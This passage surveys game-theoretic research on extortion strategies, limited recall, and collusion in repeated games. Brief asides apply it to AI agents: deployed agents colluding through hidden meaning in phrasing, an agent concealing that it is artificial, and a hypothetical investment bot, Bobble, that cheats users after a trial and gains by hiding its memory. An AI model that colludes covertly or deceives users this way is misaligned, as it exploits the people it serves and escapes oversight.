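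Remembering a second round allows other kinds of control. In *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, Ueda (2020) constructs rules that constrain the products of payoffs in successive rounds. One of them extends tit-for-tat. It cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. When only one player defected in the last round, the rule's move depends on the round before. If both players made the same move then, the rule tosses a coin, as if the defection might have been a mistake. If the same player defected alone in both rounds, the rule defects, and if the players took turns defecting alone, it cooperates.

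With the standard payoffs, Ueda's equation for this rule means that the player's average lead over the opponent is 5 times the difference between how often one side exploits the other twice in a row and how often exploitation switches sides from one round to the next. So the player controls a feature of the order of play that a memory-one rule cannot refer to, but this doesn't raise the 13/3 ceiling.

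In some other games, a committed player does need a longer memory. Gupta, Schewe and Wojtczak (2015), in *Making the Best of Limited Memory in Multi-Player Discounted Sum Games*, study games in which players move a token around a graph and earn a payoff at each step, with later payoffs counting for less. One player (the *leader*) commits to a strategy first, and nobody randomises.

In one of the paper's examples, with a discount factor of 1/2, another player can send the token to the leader's position or refuse and earn 0. If the leader would move the token on at once, the other player would lose 3 in total by sending it, so it refuses. If the leader would keep the token forever, both earn 1. The leader does best by holding the token for exactly two extra turns, which requires it to count. This earns the leader 1.5 and leaves the other player at 0, just willing to take part.

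As the discount factor approaches 1, the leader has to keep a longer count. Gupta and colleagues also construct a two-player game with a discount factor of 2/3 in which the leader's best strategy needs unlimited memory. The leader has to deliver an exact discounted total through non-random choices, and no sequence that a finite memory can produce adds up to that total.

The ban on randomising matters because randomness can replace memory. In the first example, a leader with no memory who moves the token on with probability 1/7 each turn also earns 1.5 on average and leaves the other player at 0. An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma uses its probabilities for the same purpose. An agent that must act deterministically, perhaps because its developers want reproducible decisions, may therefore need more memory to commit effectively than one that can randomise.

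### Opponents that improve step by step

Press and Dyson first tested extortion on simulated learners. The extortioner kept a fixed rule with a factor of 5, while the opponent repeatedly made small changes to its four probabilities in whatever direction raised its own payoff. They ran ten versions, which differed in how easily the opponent could change each probability. In all ten, the opponent reached the extortioner's best outcome, where the extortioner scored 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. Many further runs ended the same way, but they did not prove that every run must.

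Chen and Zinger later proved this result for undiscounted play in a subset of prisoner's dilemmas, according to *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022), which extends it to discounted play. The paper shows that raising any of the opponent's four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, never lowers the opponent's payoff. Raising its chance of cooperating in the first round can lower the payoff at first, but not once the other four have risen far enough. Every path along which the opponent keeps improving its payoff therefore ends in full cooperation. With the standard payoffs, the proof requires a discount factor above 1/2, because zero-determinant strategies of this kind do not exist when players are less patient than that.

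The learners in this theory can calculate exactly how each small change would affect their long-run payoff. A real learner has to estimate this effect from a random sequence of moves, and it may also optimize for something other than its own payoff.

### Extortion against people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each against a computer program. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. The game used the standard payoffs, with each point worth ten cents.

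Some students played against an extortioner with a factor of 3 or 1.5. Others played against a *generous* zero-determinant strategy, whose payoff falls further below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 than its opponent's does whenever play falls short of full cooperation. Against all four programs, a student who wanted the most money should have cooperated in every round.

Both extortioners earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs. The extortioners made 1.92 points per round with the higher factor and 2.08 with the lower one, while the generous programs made 2.37 and 2.35. In theory, an extortioner with a factor of 3 can make at most 3.73. Students cooperated in only 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortioners and in 67.7 percent against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated.

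By refusing to cooperate fully, students gave up money to reduce the extortioner's payoff. Against the harsher program, each 10 percent reduction in a student's cooperation cost the student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues consider whether the students had too little time to learn, but point out that the generous programs did much better even though they were just as complex and gave similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the participants also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. A later paper, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalyses these data and casts doubt on whether selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt.

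In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied the number of rounds and what students knew about their opponent. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32, and each group played at least 60 or at least 500 rounds against either the harsher extortioner or its generous counterpart from the earlier study. They told half of the groups that they faced a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they faced a fixed opponent.

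Extortion earned more than generosity in only one of the four settings, long matches in which people knew they were playing a program. In those matches, the extortioners averaged 2.94 a round and the generous programs 2.26. Human cooperation with the extortioners rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100, and over the final 60 rounds the extortioners averaged 3.13, above the payoff for mutual cooperation. When people did not know they were playing a program, the generous programs earned more in both short and long matches, and cooperation with extortioners fell during the long ones. In short matches against a known program, extortion and generosity did not differ significantly in earnings.

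So people needed both a long match and the knowledge that they were playing a program. They may have realised that refusing would not change the program's rule, or they may have cared less about fairness towards a machine. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. An artificial agent playing against people would benefit from either reaction, unless it concealed that it was artificial.

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), the human players could themselves become extortioners. One member of each group played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, this central player could replace one of the two partners with an idle third person after every ten rounds, and in 17 groups the central player could not replace anyone. Hilbe and colleagues counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated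 at least 10 percent less than their partners and if the partner who cooperated less also earned less than the other partner.

Only 1 of the 17 central players without the power to replace partners met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. The groups differed in nothing else, so the power to replace partners clearly made extortion more common. The 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while both sides earned 22.1 in the other groups with replacement. Players chose whether to extort, so part of the difference in earnings may come from some partners being easier to exploit. All players saw every past decision, so the extortioners' leverage came from being able to replace a partner and had little to do with memory.

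Rewards for winning can also sustain extortion. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one designated player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than their partner. In others, either player could win the bonus, and the rest had no bonus. Cooperation was 55 percent without a bonus and 35 percent in both settings with one.

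Ten of the 18 designated players earned the bonus. Players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative later in the match, even though their partners kept punishing them by defecting. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than the generous players in pairs where no bonus was offered. The bonus was larger than the average player's earnings from the game, about €9.30 in the pairs with a designated player. A developer who scores an agent by whether it beats its counterpart would create the same incentive, and the agent could then accept a lower payoff in order to finish ahead.

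People can succeed at extortion without a bonus or a replacement option. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people tried to take more than their opponents in repeated social dilemmas, but succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

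### When extortioners meet

Two extortioners cannot each have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they end up defecting against each other and earn 1 each. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forces the two payoffs to be equal.

Extortioners meet each other more often as extortion spreads. Suppose a large population contains only extortioners with a factor of 3 and unconditional cooperators, who are the easiest victims. An extortioner earns 3.73 against a cooperator but only 1 against another extortioner. A cooperator earns 1.91 against an extortioner and 3 against another cooperator. Once extortioners make up more than four-ninths of the population, they earn less on average than the cooperators.

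An extortioner can therefore win its matches and still do badly overall. In *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wang and Lin (2017) prove that a memory-one strategy never earns less than its opponent in the long run if and only if it never cooperates after mutual defection and p₂ and p₃ add up to at most 1. In the standard game, all extortionate strategies meet these conditions, and so does tit-for-tat.

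Wang and Lin also describe a 2012 tournament in which Stewart and Plotkin entered an extortioner with a factor of 2. It won more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but its average score was the second worst, just above constant defection's. A generous zero-determinant strategy had the highest average score, though it won no matches.

Stewart and Plotkin explain this result for evolving populations, where strategies that earn more tend to spread. They call a strategy robust if natural selection never favours a newcomer replacing it. In any population of more than two players, some generous strategy can replace every extortionate one. To be robust, a generous strategy must not be too forgiving. In a population of 100, the opponent must lose at least 51 percent as much as the generous player does whenever play falls short of full cooperation.

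Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy. These populations moved towards generosity. When they allowed every memory-one strategy, populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than chance would predict, except when the population was very small. Extortion does better in very small populations because a player who lowers its rival's payoff there also noticeably lowers the average payoff it has to beat.

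### Replies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson fix the extortioner's rule and let the opponent adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fix the opponent's strategy and let the extortioner adapt. They call a strategy *unbending* if an extortioner earns less against it the more it demands. Against such a strategy, an extortioner that can change its extortion factor earns the most by lowering it to 1, which splits the surplus equally.

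Many generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending. Consider one that loses two points for every point its opponent loses relative to mutual cooperation. The extortioner's rule fixes one line of possible payoffs and the generous player's rule fixes another, so the match has to end where the lines cross:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner earns against constant cooperation | Extortioner earns against the generous strategy | Generous player earns |
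|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

Against constant cooperation, a greedier extortioner earns more. Against the generous strategy, it earns less.

The table also shows that if the extortioner never changes its factor of 3, the generous player earns 1.40 by resisting, when it could have earned 1.91 by cooperating fully. Resisting therefore benefits the generous player only if the extortioner gives way. This resembles an ultimatum, in which each side wants to be the one who cannot back down.

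Chen and Fu also simulate cases where the two sides adapt at different speeds. They find that the unbending player can bring about fairness and cooperation even if it learns quickly, as long as it stays somewhat unbending.

An unbending strategy needs at most one round of memory and doesn't have to be generous. An optimisation program produced one example, the PSO Gambler. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting its opponent. It cooperates with probability 0.52 after its opponent exploits it and 0.12 after mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 3 earns about 1.91 a round against the PSO Gambler, little more than half of what the extortioner would earn against an opponent that always cooperates.

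In Chen and Fu's simulated populations of 100 players, extortion almost disappeared under strong selection, while the PSO Gambler, generous strategies and tit-for-tat all did better than average. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) extends this to populations where players interact with their neighbours. In these populations, the share of PSO Gamblers stays almost constant as the extortion factor rises, which limits how much extortion harms cooperation.

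Extortion also depends on the stage game. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a round in which only one player defects gives the two players 5 points in total, while mutual defection gives them 2. Chen and Fu show that extortioners can lose to their opponents in games where mutual defection gives the larger total, because average payoffs can then fall below the mutual-defection level. When they do, the extortioner's rule still multiplies the opponent's surplus over that level, but the surplus is negative, so the extortioner takes the larger loss.

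In one of their examples, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 3. *Win-stay, lose-shift* is a memory-one strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, it loses 0.17 a round and the extortioner loses 0.52, so both do worse than they would under mutual defection. An agent that uses an extortionate rule in a dispute where conflict is this costly could therefore end up with less than its target, even if the target remembers only the last round.

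## Where longer recall pays: an opponent whose rule is unknown

A player who knows the opponent's fixed rule needs no more recall than the rule uses, but discovering the rule by watching takes more, sometimes far more. In the simplest example, *matching pennies*, a hider and a guesser each choose heads or tails at the same time. The guesser wins the round if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so we only need to track the share of rounds each side wins.

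Either player can guarantee winning half of the rounds, on average, by choosing every move with a fair coin toss. Game theorists call this guaranteed share the *value* of the game. Memory doesn't help against an opponent who plays this way, because past tosses carry no information about the next one. It can help only if the opponent's moves follow some pattern.

### Looking up a pattern

Suppose the hider always plays the opposite of its own move two rounds ago. Its moves then cycle heads, heads, tails, tails (H, H, T, T), and a guesser who knows the rule wins every round with two rounds of recall. With one round of recall, the guesser can still win three rounds out of four:

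| Round of the cycle | Hider | Guesser | Winner | Guesser's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | Guesser | H |
| 2 | H | H | Guesser | H |
| 3 | T | H | Hider | T |
| 4 | T | T | Guesser | H |

After round 1 and again after round 2, the guesser remembers the same thing, two heads, but the hider's next move is different each time. The guesser plays heads both times and loses round 3. From that mismatch it can work out where it is in the cycle. A player can thus use its own moves as notes, though it loses some rounds by doing so.

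This trick requires the guesser to see the hider's moves. In *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality*, Renault, Scarsini and Tomala (2007) study players who cannot see each other's moves, so each must produce its whole sequence from its own last few moves. A guesser who knows the hider's sequence and has at least as much recall copies it and wins every round. If it recalls one round less than the hider, it does much worse.

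For example, a hider with three rounds of recall can repeat the seven moves H, H, H, T, T, H, T. A guesser with two rounds of recall can only produce cycles of up to four moves. Because seven is prime, no such cycle stays in step with the hider's, and the guesser can do no better than play heads every time, which wins four rounds in seven. As both memories grow, with the guesser always one round short, the guesser's share of wins falls towards half. One extra round of recall therefore takes the hider from losing every round to winning nearly half of them.

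Now suppose the guesser sees everything but knows only that the hider's next move depends on the hider's own last two moves. The hider can follow each of the four possible two-move patterns with heads or tails, so there are 16 possible rules. The guesser can find the previous time the hider made the same two moves it has just made, and guess the move that followed. Once play has settled, every pattern that occurs recurs within four rounds, so six rounds of recall are enough to win every time.

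If the hider uses its own last *k* moves, the same method needs 2ᵏ + *k* rounds of recall:

| Hider's recall | Number of possible rules | Recall that wins every round if the guesser knows the rule | Recall that wins every round if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 5 | 37 |
| 10 | a 309-digit number | 10 | 1,034 |
| 20 | a 315,653-digit number | 20 | 1,048,596 |

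A guesser who remembers the whole match makes few mistakes. In *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009), the guesser predicts whichever move most of the remaining candidates for the opponent's rule would make, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the candidates. With 16 candidates it can be wrong at most four times, and with 4.3 billion at most 32 times. In a long match, so few mistakes have almost no effect on the guesser's overall result.

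### Why the longer memory has to be so much longer

Most of the theory of zero-sum games with limited recall assumes that each player draws one rule at random before the match and then follows it without randomizing again. Neyman and Okada suggest thinking of this as meeting one agent from a large population, each with its own fixed rule. The other player doesn't know which rule the agent has, but a long memory can help it find out. If the hider could toss a new coin every round, it would secure half of the rounds with no memory.

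A hider with short recall can still be very hard to predict. Suppose it recalls only the last 40 rounds. Before the match it tosses a coin 100,000 times, and then it plays the results in order, over and over. It can find its place in the string from its own last 40 moves, as long as no run of 40 occurs twice. The chance of such a repeat is less than half a percent, and the hider can toss a new string if it finds one.

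A guesser with 1,000 rounds of recall has 25 times the hider's memory but never sees the same part of the string twice within its window. It could use its own moves to store notes about the string, but at the start of each pass its memory holds only 1,000 rounds of two moves each, or 2,000 bits. By a lemma of Neyman and Okada, which Bavly and Peretz (2019) use in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, this information has to be spread over all 100,000 tosses. The guesser therefore has an average of at most 0.02 bits a round, when it would need one bit to know the toss.

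| Guesser's recall | Most it can know about each toss | Most rounds it can win |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 bits | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 bits | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 bits | 76% |
| 100,000 | 1 bit | 100% |

The hider can double the length of its string for every two rounds of recall it adds. With 60 rounds of recall, it could use a string of 100 million tosses. A guesser that remembered 50,000 rounds, about what a million-token context window can hold, would win at most 52 percent of the time.

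The same is true of zero-sum games in general. Bavly and Peretz credit Lehrer (1988) with showing that the player with longer recall gains nothing in the limit if its recall grows more slowly than exponentially in the other's. If its recall grows exponentially at a high enough rate, that player does as well as if it saw each of the opponent's moves in advance. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the value of such a game in terms of the stage game, the length of the match and each player's recall.

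### Counting internal states instead of rounds

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, called its size. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, its current state determines its move, and its next state depends on the current one and on the other players' moves. An automaton that plays matching pennies with *m* rounds of recall may need as many as 4ᵐ states, so ten rounds of recall can require about a million.

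Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proves that as both machines grow, the result approaches the ordinary value of the game, even if one machine's size is the square, cube or another polynomial of the other's. A billion is the cube of a thousand, so by this standard a machine with a billion states has no lasting edge over one with a thousand. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, find that a guesser needs roughly 2ᵏ states to win almost every round against a hider with *k* states. That is about a million states for a hider with 20, and a 302-digit number for a hider with 1,000.

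The guesser stores a list of random strings of guesses, each slightly longer than *k*, and tries them one after another. A random string gets *k* guesses in a row right with probability 1/2ᵏ, so a list of about 2ᵏ strings will probably contain a success. A hider with *k* states has to return to an earlier state within *k* + 1 rounds. If the guesser then repeats the guesses it made between those two visits, the hider repeats the moves that lost. The guesser can keep repeating them and win every round without working out the hider's whole rule.

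A somewhat shorter list is enough if the guesser accepts a few losses within the loop. Neyman and Spencer show that the guesser still wins nearly every round with about 1.999ᵏ states. When they wrote, it was not known how well the guesser could do with far fewer states, such as 1.5ᵏ.

### What protects the weaker player

Neyman and Okada prove that a hider can secure the value of the game against a guesser with perfect recall if the hider's own recall grows in proportion to the logarithm of the round number and the constant of proportionality is large enough. The base-two logarithm is only about 20 after a million rounds and 30 after a billion, so the hider can forget almost everything. If the constant is too small, the hider can secure no more than a fully predictable player could, which is nothing in matching pennies.

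Neyman and Okada also cover players who are only partly predictable. If the hider's set of rules supplies at most half a bit of unpredictability per round, the hider can win at most a quarter of the rounds against a guesser with perfect recall. It can reach that limit by tossing a fair coin in every other round and playing heads in the rest, since it wins half of the coin-toss rounds and none of the others.

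In these models, recall measures only what a player remembers of the match. The hider with 60 rounds of recall must also store a rule that contains 100 million coin tosses. A software agent can avoid storing the tosses by computing its moves from a short secret key with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from real coin tosses. Such generators exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on these functions but have not proved that they exist.

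Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, show that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can gain a noticeable advantage in any repeated zero-sum game that calls for randomising when the other player's supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If they do exist, a short random key is enough to protect that player against opponents with realistic computing power. In matching pennies, then, a rival's long memory is little threat to an agent with a good random number generator. It is more dangerous to an agent that improvises its "random" moves, as it is to people, who are bad at producing random sequences.

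### Two players against a third

In a three-player game, two players can use their shared memory against the third. Bavly and Peretz's example is a three-player version of matching pennies, which we can picture as two attackers and a target who each choose left or right. The target loses a point if both attackers choose its side, and otherwise loses nothing. If the attackers toss separate coins, the target loses an average of a quarter of a point per round. If they shared one hidden coin, they would always choose the same side, and the target would lose an average of half a point.

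The attackers have no private channel and draw their rules independently, so they can coordinate only through earlier rounds, which the target also saw. If the target remembers the whole match, the attackers' next moves are independent as far as it can tell, and it loses only the quarter. But if it has forgotten the rounds they use to coordinate, it faces two opponents who move together in a way it cannot predict.

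Peretz shows in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) that this can happen even when all three have the same recall. Two attackers with recall *k* can repeat a sequence of 2*k* coordinated moves that looks newly randomized each round to an observer who sees fewer than the last 2*k* rounds of their play. Even a target with recall 1.9*k* couldn't distinguish the attackers' moves from coordinated random play by looking at those moves alone, although it might still use its own moves to record information about earlier rounds.

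A much longer memory may not help the target either. For any ratio of recall lengths, such as ten to one, Peretz constructs games in which two attackers with the shorter recall hold the target to almost the payoff it would get if they shared a coin hidden from it. He starts with any three-player game and gives one attacker many interchangeable copies of one of its actions. The copies have the same payoffs, but the attacker's choice among them can carry extra information. This matters for collusion among deployed agents, because agents that negotiate in prose can say the same thing in many ways.

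The target's loss can be nearly as large as the payoffs allow. In a seminar abstract, Peretz (2016), *The Minmax Value in Three-Person Repeated Games with Stationary Bounded Recall*, describes games in which the target could secure a payoff of 1 against independent attackers but gets almost 0 in the repeated game. But he also announces that in any *given* game, some ratio is large enough to protect the target.

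Bavly and Peretz calculate how fast this protection grows. The attackers drew their rules independently, so only the last *k* rounds, which both remember, can link their future moves. Each round of their game has eight possible outcomes, so *k* rounds hold 3*k* bits, and the attackers can get at most twice that, 6*k* bits, of coordination from them. A target with recall *m* can plan over about *m* rounds at a time, so it faces an average of at most 6*k*/*m* bits of coordination per round. A shared hidden coin would give the attackers one bit per round.

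| Target's recall divided by the attackers' | Most coordination per round | Most the target loses per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 bits | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.06 bits | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 bits | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 bits | 0.26 |

These are limits for large memories, and the attackers may not be able to reach them. The limits fall towards 0.25, the target's loss against independent attackers. To lose less than that, the target needs exponentially longer recall than the attackers, as in the two-player game. It can then predict both attackers and avoid losing at all.

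The target also has to use its memory carefully, because the attackers see its moves and could use them to coordinate. Bavly and Peretz's target therefore divides the match into blocks and draws a random plan for each, chosen to do well whatever the attackers remember when the block starts. It uses a long series of independently drawn plans before repeating any.

The strongest threat against a player is the worst payoff the others can force on it. In a long repeated game, almost any division of payoffs can be stable if it leaves every player at least as well off as that threat would. If two attackers can credibly threaten the target with a loss of 0.5 instead of 0.25, they can make it accept a worse agreement. Their leverage comes from what they remember together, even if the target remembers more than either of them.

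### When both sides learn

The players in these theorems keep the same rules throughout the match. In *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) instead let both players of a zero-sum game adjust their probabilities step by step, each in the direction that raises its own long-run payoff. In matching pennies, two players without memory circle the fifty-fifty equilibrium without settling there. Players move away from the equilibrium if both remember one round, but end up there if only one does.

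The player with memory learns to exploit any bias in the other's play. Suppose the guesser repeats the hider's last move with probability 0.8. A hider that plays heads 70 percent of the time loses about 55 percent of the rounds, and one that always plays heads loses 80 percent. Only a hider that plays heads exactly half the time wins half the rounds. The hider therefore learns to play this way, so the guesser's longer memory gives it an advantage only until the hider's bias is gone.

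Fujimoto and colleagues prove this for two-action games in which one player remembers one round and the other none, provided the players start close enough to a suitable equilibrium. In simulations, they also found it when one player remembered two rounds and the other one or none, and in versions of rock-paper-scissors with three and four actions. Their learners, like the simulated ones that faced extortioners, know their payoffs exactly. A learner that doesn't might stay exploitable for much longer.

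### When better recall makes a player worse off

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) studies games in which players move in sequence and may forget what they knew earlier. It defines the *value of recall* as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by their payoff without it. For a player who acts alone and plays optimally, this ratio is never below 1, because they can always ignore what they remember.

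The value of recall can also be very large. Suppose a player wins a prize only by choosing left five times and then right five times, but forgets after each choice how many it has made. The best it can do is choose at random, which succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. With perfect recall it always succeeds, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two success rates, is 1,024. Berker and colleagues prove that recall can help a lone optimal player only if the player cannot tell repeated visits to the same decision apart, as in this example, or if the game involves chance.

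In a two-player game, better recall can hurt both players. In one example, Alice considers trusting her money to Bobble, an investment bot that starts with a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and leaves with her money, but if it cheats afterwards, it keeps all of it.

Suppose Alice starts with 1. Honest investment would give each of them 10, while cheating after the trial would give Bobble 15 and Alice nothing. If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, it has to cheat with the same probability *q* in both stages. Its expected payoff is then 10 − 5*q* − 5*q*², which is highest when it never cheats. Alice can work this out, so she trusts Bobble, and both earn 10.

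With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well during the trial and cheat afterwards, because 15 is more than 10. Alice can work this out, so she takes her 1 and Bobble gets nothing. Berker and colleagues prove that in games like this, perfect recall can shrink both players' payoffs to an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would be without it.

Bobble loses because Alice *knows* it can remember. If it gained perfect recall without her knowledge, she would still trust it, and it would take the 15. Forgetfulness helps Bobble only because others can see that it commits Bobble to honesty. A developer who wanted others to trust such an agent would therefore have to let them check what it can remember.

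## Longer memory in populations and tournaments

The best short-memory rule depends on the opponent, but a player who meets many opponents has to use one rule against all of them. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is best to cooperate against tit-for-tat and defect against tit-for-two-tats, but a player who remembers only one round can't do both.

A player that remembers two rounds can exploit tit-for-two-tats and still cooperate with tit-for-tat after the first round. It defects first, then cooperates, and after that defects only if it exploited the opponent two rounds ago and both players cooperated in the last round. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, so the player never defects again and averages 3 points per round in the long run. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against a single defection, so the player defects every other round and averages 4.

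In a population, a player also meets copies of itself. Two copies of this player defect in round 1 and then cooperate forever, so each earns 3. Extortioners earn only 1 against their own copies, which is the main reason they do badly in large populations.

### When the shorter memory wins

Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, simulated learning between players who remember different amounts. The players repeat a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by 1. An unconditional player remembers nothing and sets a single probability of cooperating. A reactive player sets two probabilities, one for each possible last move by the opponent, and a memory-one player sets four, one for each combination of both players' last moves.

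At each step, one of the two players draws a random new strategy of its own kind and compares its payoff against the current opponent, π′, with its present payoff, π. It switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))), where β is the *strength of selection*. If the new strategy would earn 0.1 more, the player switches about 52 percent of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 100. Schmid and colleagues ran a billion steps for each pairing and averaged the payoffs. These are some of their results for β = 100:

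| Cost of cooperating | Memory-one against memory-one | Reactive against memory-one | Memory-one against reactive | Reactive against reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.538 |
| 0.2 | 0.478 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.382 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.114 |

At a cost of 0.1, a player earns more with the longer memory than with the shorter one against either of these opponents. The memory-one player still earns slightly less than its reactive opponent (0.559 against 0.566), so the longer memory raises its payoff without putting it ahead. At a cost of 0.2, a player earns the most with the same memory length as its opponent.

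At a cost of 0.5, a reactive player earns more than a memory-one player against either opponent, but two reactive players earn less than two memory-one players would. Choosing a memory capacity is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, in which choosing the shorter memory amounts to defecting. Schmid and colleagues call this a *memory dilemma*. They also let the more successful capacities spread through a large population. With a cost of 0.6 and β = 10, any mixture of the three kinds of player ended up entirely reactive, with an average payoff of 0.140, whereas a population of memory-one players would have earned 0.154.

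Memory-one players never took over when β was 10 or less, and at β = 1 unconditional players beat the other two kinds. Even at β = 1,000, memory-one players beat the other two kinds head to head only at the lowest cost tested, 0.1. But if we also count what each kind earned against itself, memory-one players had the highest total at every cost up to 0.7.

Every reactive strategy is also a memory-one strategy, so the memory-one player could have used the same strategy as its opponent. It loses because it searches a larger space at random. Four random probabilities tend to produce a middling rate of cooperation, while one or two random probabilities more often produce a rate near 0 or 1. When cooperation requires a large sacrifice, near-constant defection is often a good reply, and the simpler player finds it sooner.

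Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four random numbers for every player and averaging them to get the simpler strategies. The memory dilemma disappeared, and memory-one players won. When the simpler players used the most extreme number instead of the average, their advantage came back. An agent that can calculate a good reply, instead of finding one by chance, should therefore suffer much less from a longer memory.

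### When longer memory spreads

Two memory-one players do well together partly because they can recover from mistakes. If one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. A reactive player can't follow this rule because it ignores its own last move. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) simulated populations in which all players had the same memory length and sometimes made mistakes. In an example with reactive strategies that did not randomise, the population spent 61.9 percent of its time in constant defection. In an example with memory-one strategies, where cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common strategy and the population spent 10.9 percent of its time in constant defection.

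Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, extend the comparison to longer memories and larger groups. In their game, each member of a group can contribute to a common pool, which produces a benefit larger than the contribution and shared equally by the whole group. They call a cooperative strategy robust if selection never favours a non-cooperative newcomer over it. As memory grows, robust cooperative strategies become more common relative to robust defecting ones. A longer memory helps players punish rare deviations, which hurts a lone defector among cooperators but makes little difference to a lone cooperator among defectors, because the others are already defecting.

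Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve in the simulations of their 2014 preprint, *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*. Each population had ten players, who could initially remember one round. When they played in pairs, memory lengthened, cooperation spread, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. Memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations when all ten played in a single group.

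A robust strategy resists newcomers with any amount of memory, so longer memory gives a newcomer no direct advantage against it. But a non-robust strategy of the same type can replace a robust one by chance, because the two get the same payoff. Newcomers with longer memories are better, on average, at invading non-robust strategies. Longer memory often evolves even when it carries a penalty, though in the preprint's simulations with a penalty, memory settled at an intermediate length.

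The cost of cooperation does not explain why Stewart and Plotkin's results differ from those of Schmid and colleagues. In the paired simulations, a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to each player, so a cooperator loses 0.4 and the other player gains 0.6. At that ratio of two-thirds, shorter memories usually win head to head in Schmid and colleagues' model.

The difference more likely comes from how strategies spread. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, selection is strong, and a successful newcomer soon plays mostly against its own copies, so it gains if it can sustain cooperation with them. In the learning stage of Schmid and colleagues' model, each player adapts to a single opponent and gains nothing from doing well against copies of itself. Longer memory should therefore be worth most to agents that mainly deal with others like themselves. Schmid and colleagues also point out that memory changes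 much more slowly than strategies in their model.

Li and Kendall (2013), in *The Effect of Memory Size on the Evolutionary Stability of Strategies*, argue more generally for longer memory. They rate a strategy by the probability that it is a best response to an arbitrary opponent. For any strategy with limited memory, they construct an opponent that remembers one more round and against which that strategy is not a best response. They argue that the best strategy with longer memory always has a strictly higher rating than the best one with shorter memory.

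The argument for this last step has a gap. It relies on a lemma that a best response to a memory-*n* strategy eventually repeats a cycle of at most *n* moves, but the turn-taking opponent from the table of leverage remembers one round and the best response to it alternates between two moves. Even without the lemma, the best longer-memory strategy rates at least as high as the best shorter-memory one, because a player can ignore the extra rounds. The rating also does not distinguish a near-best response from a terrible one. Li and Kendall add that their results may not hold when players make mistakes.

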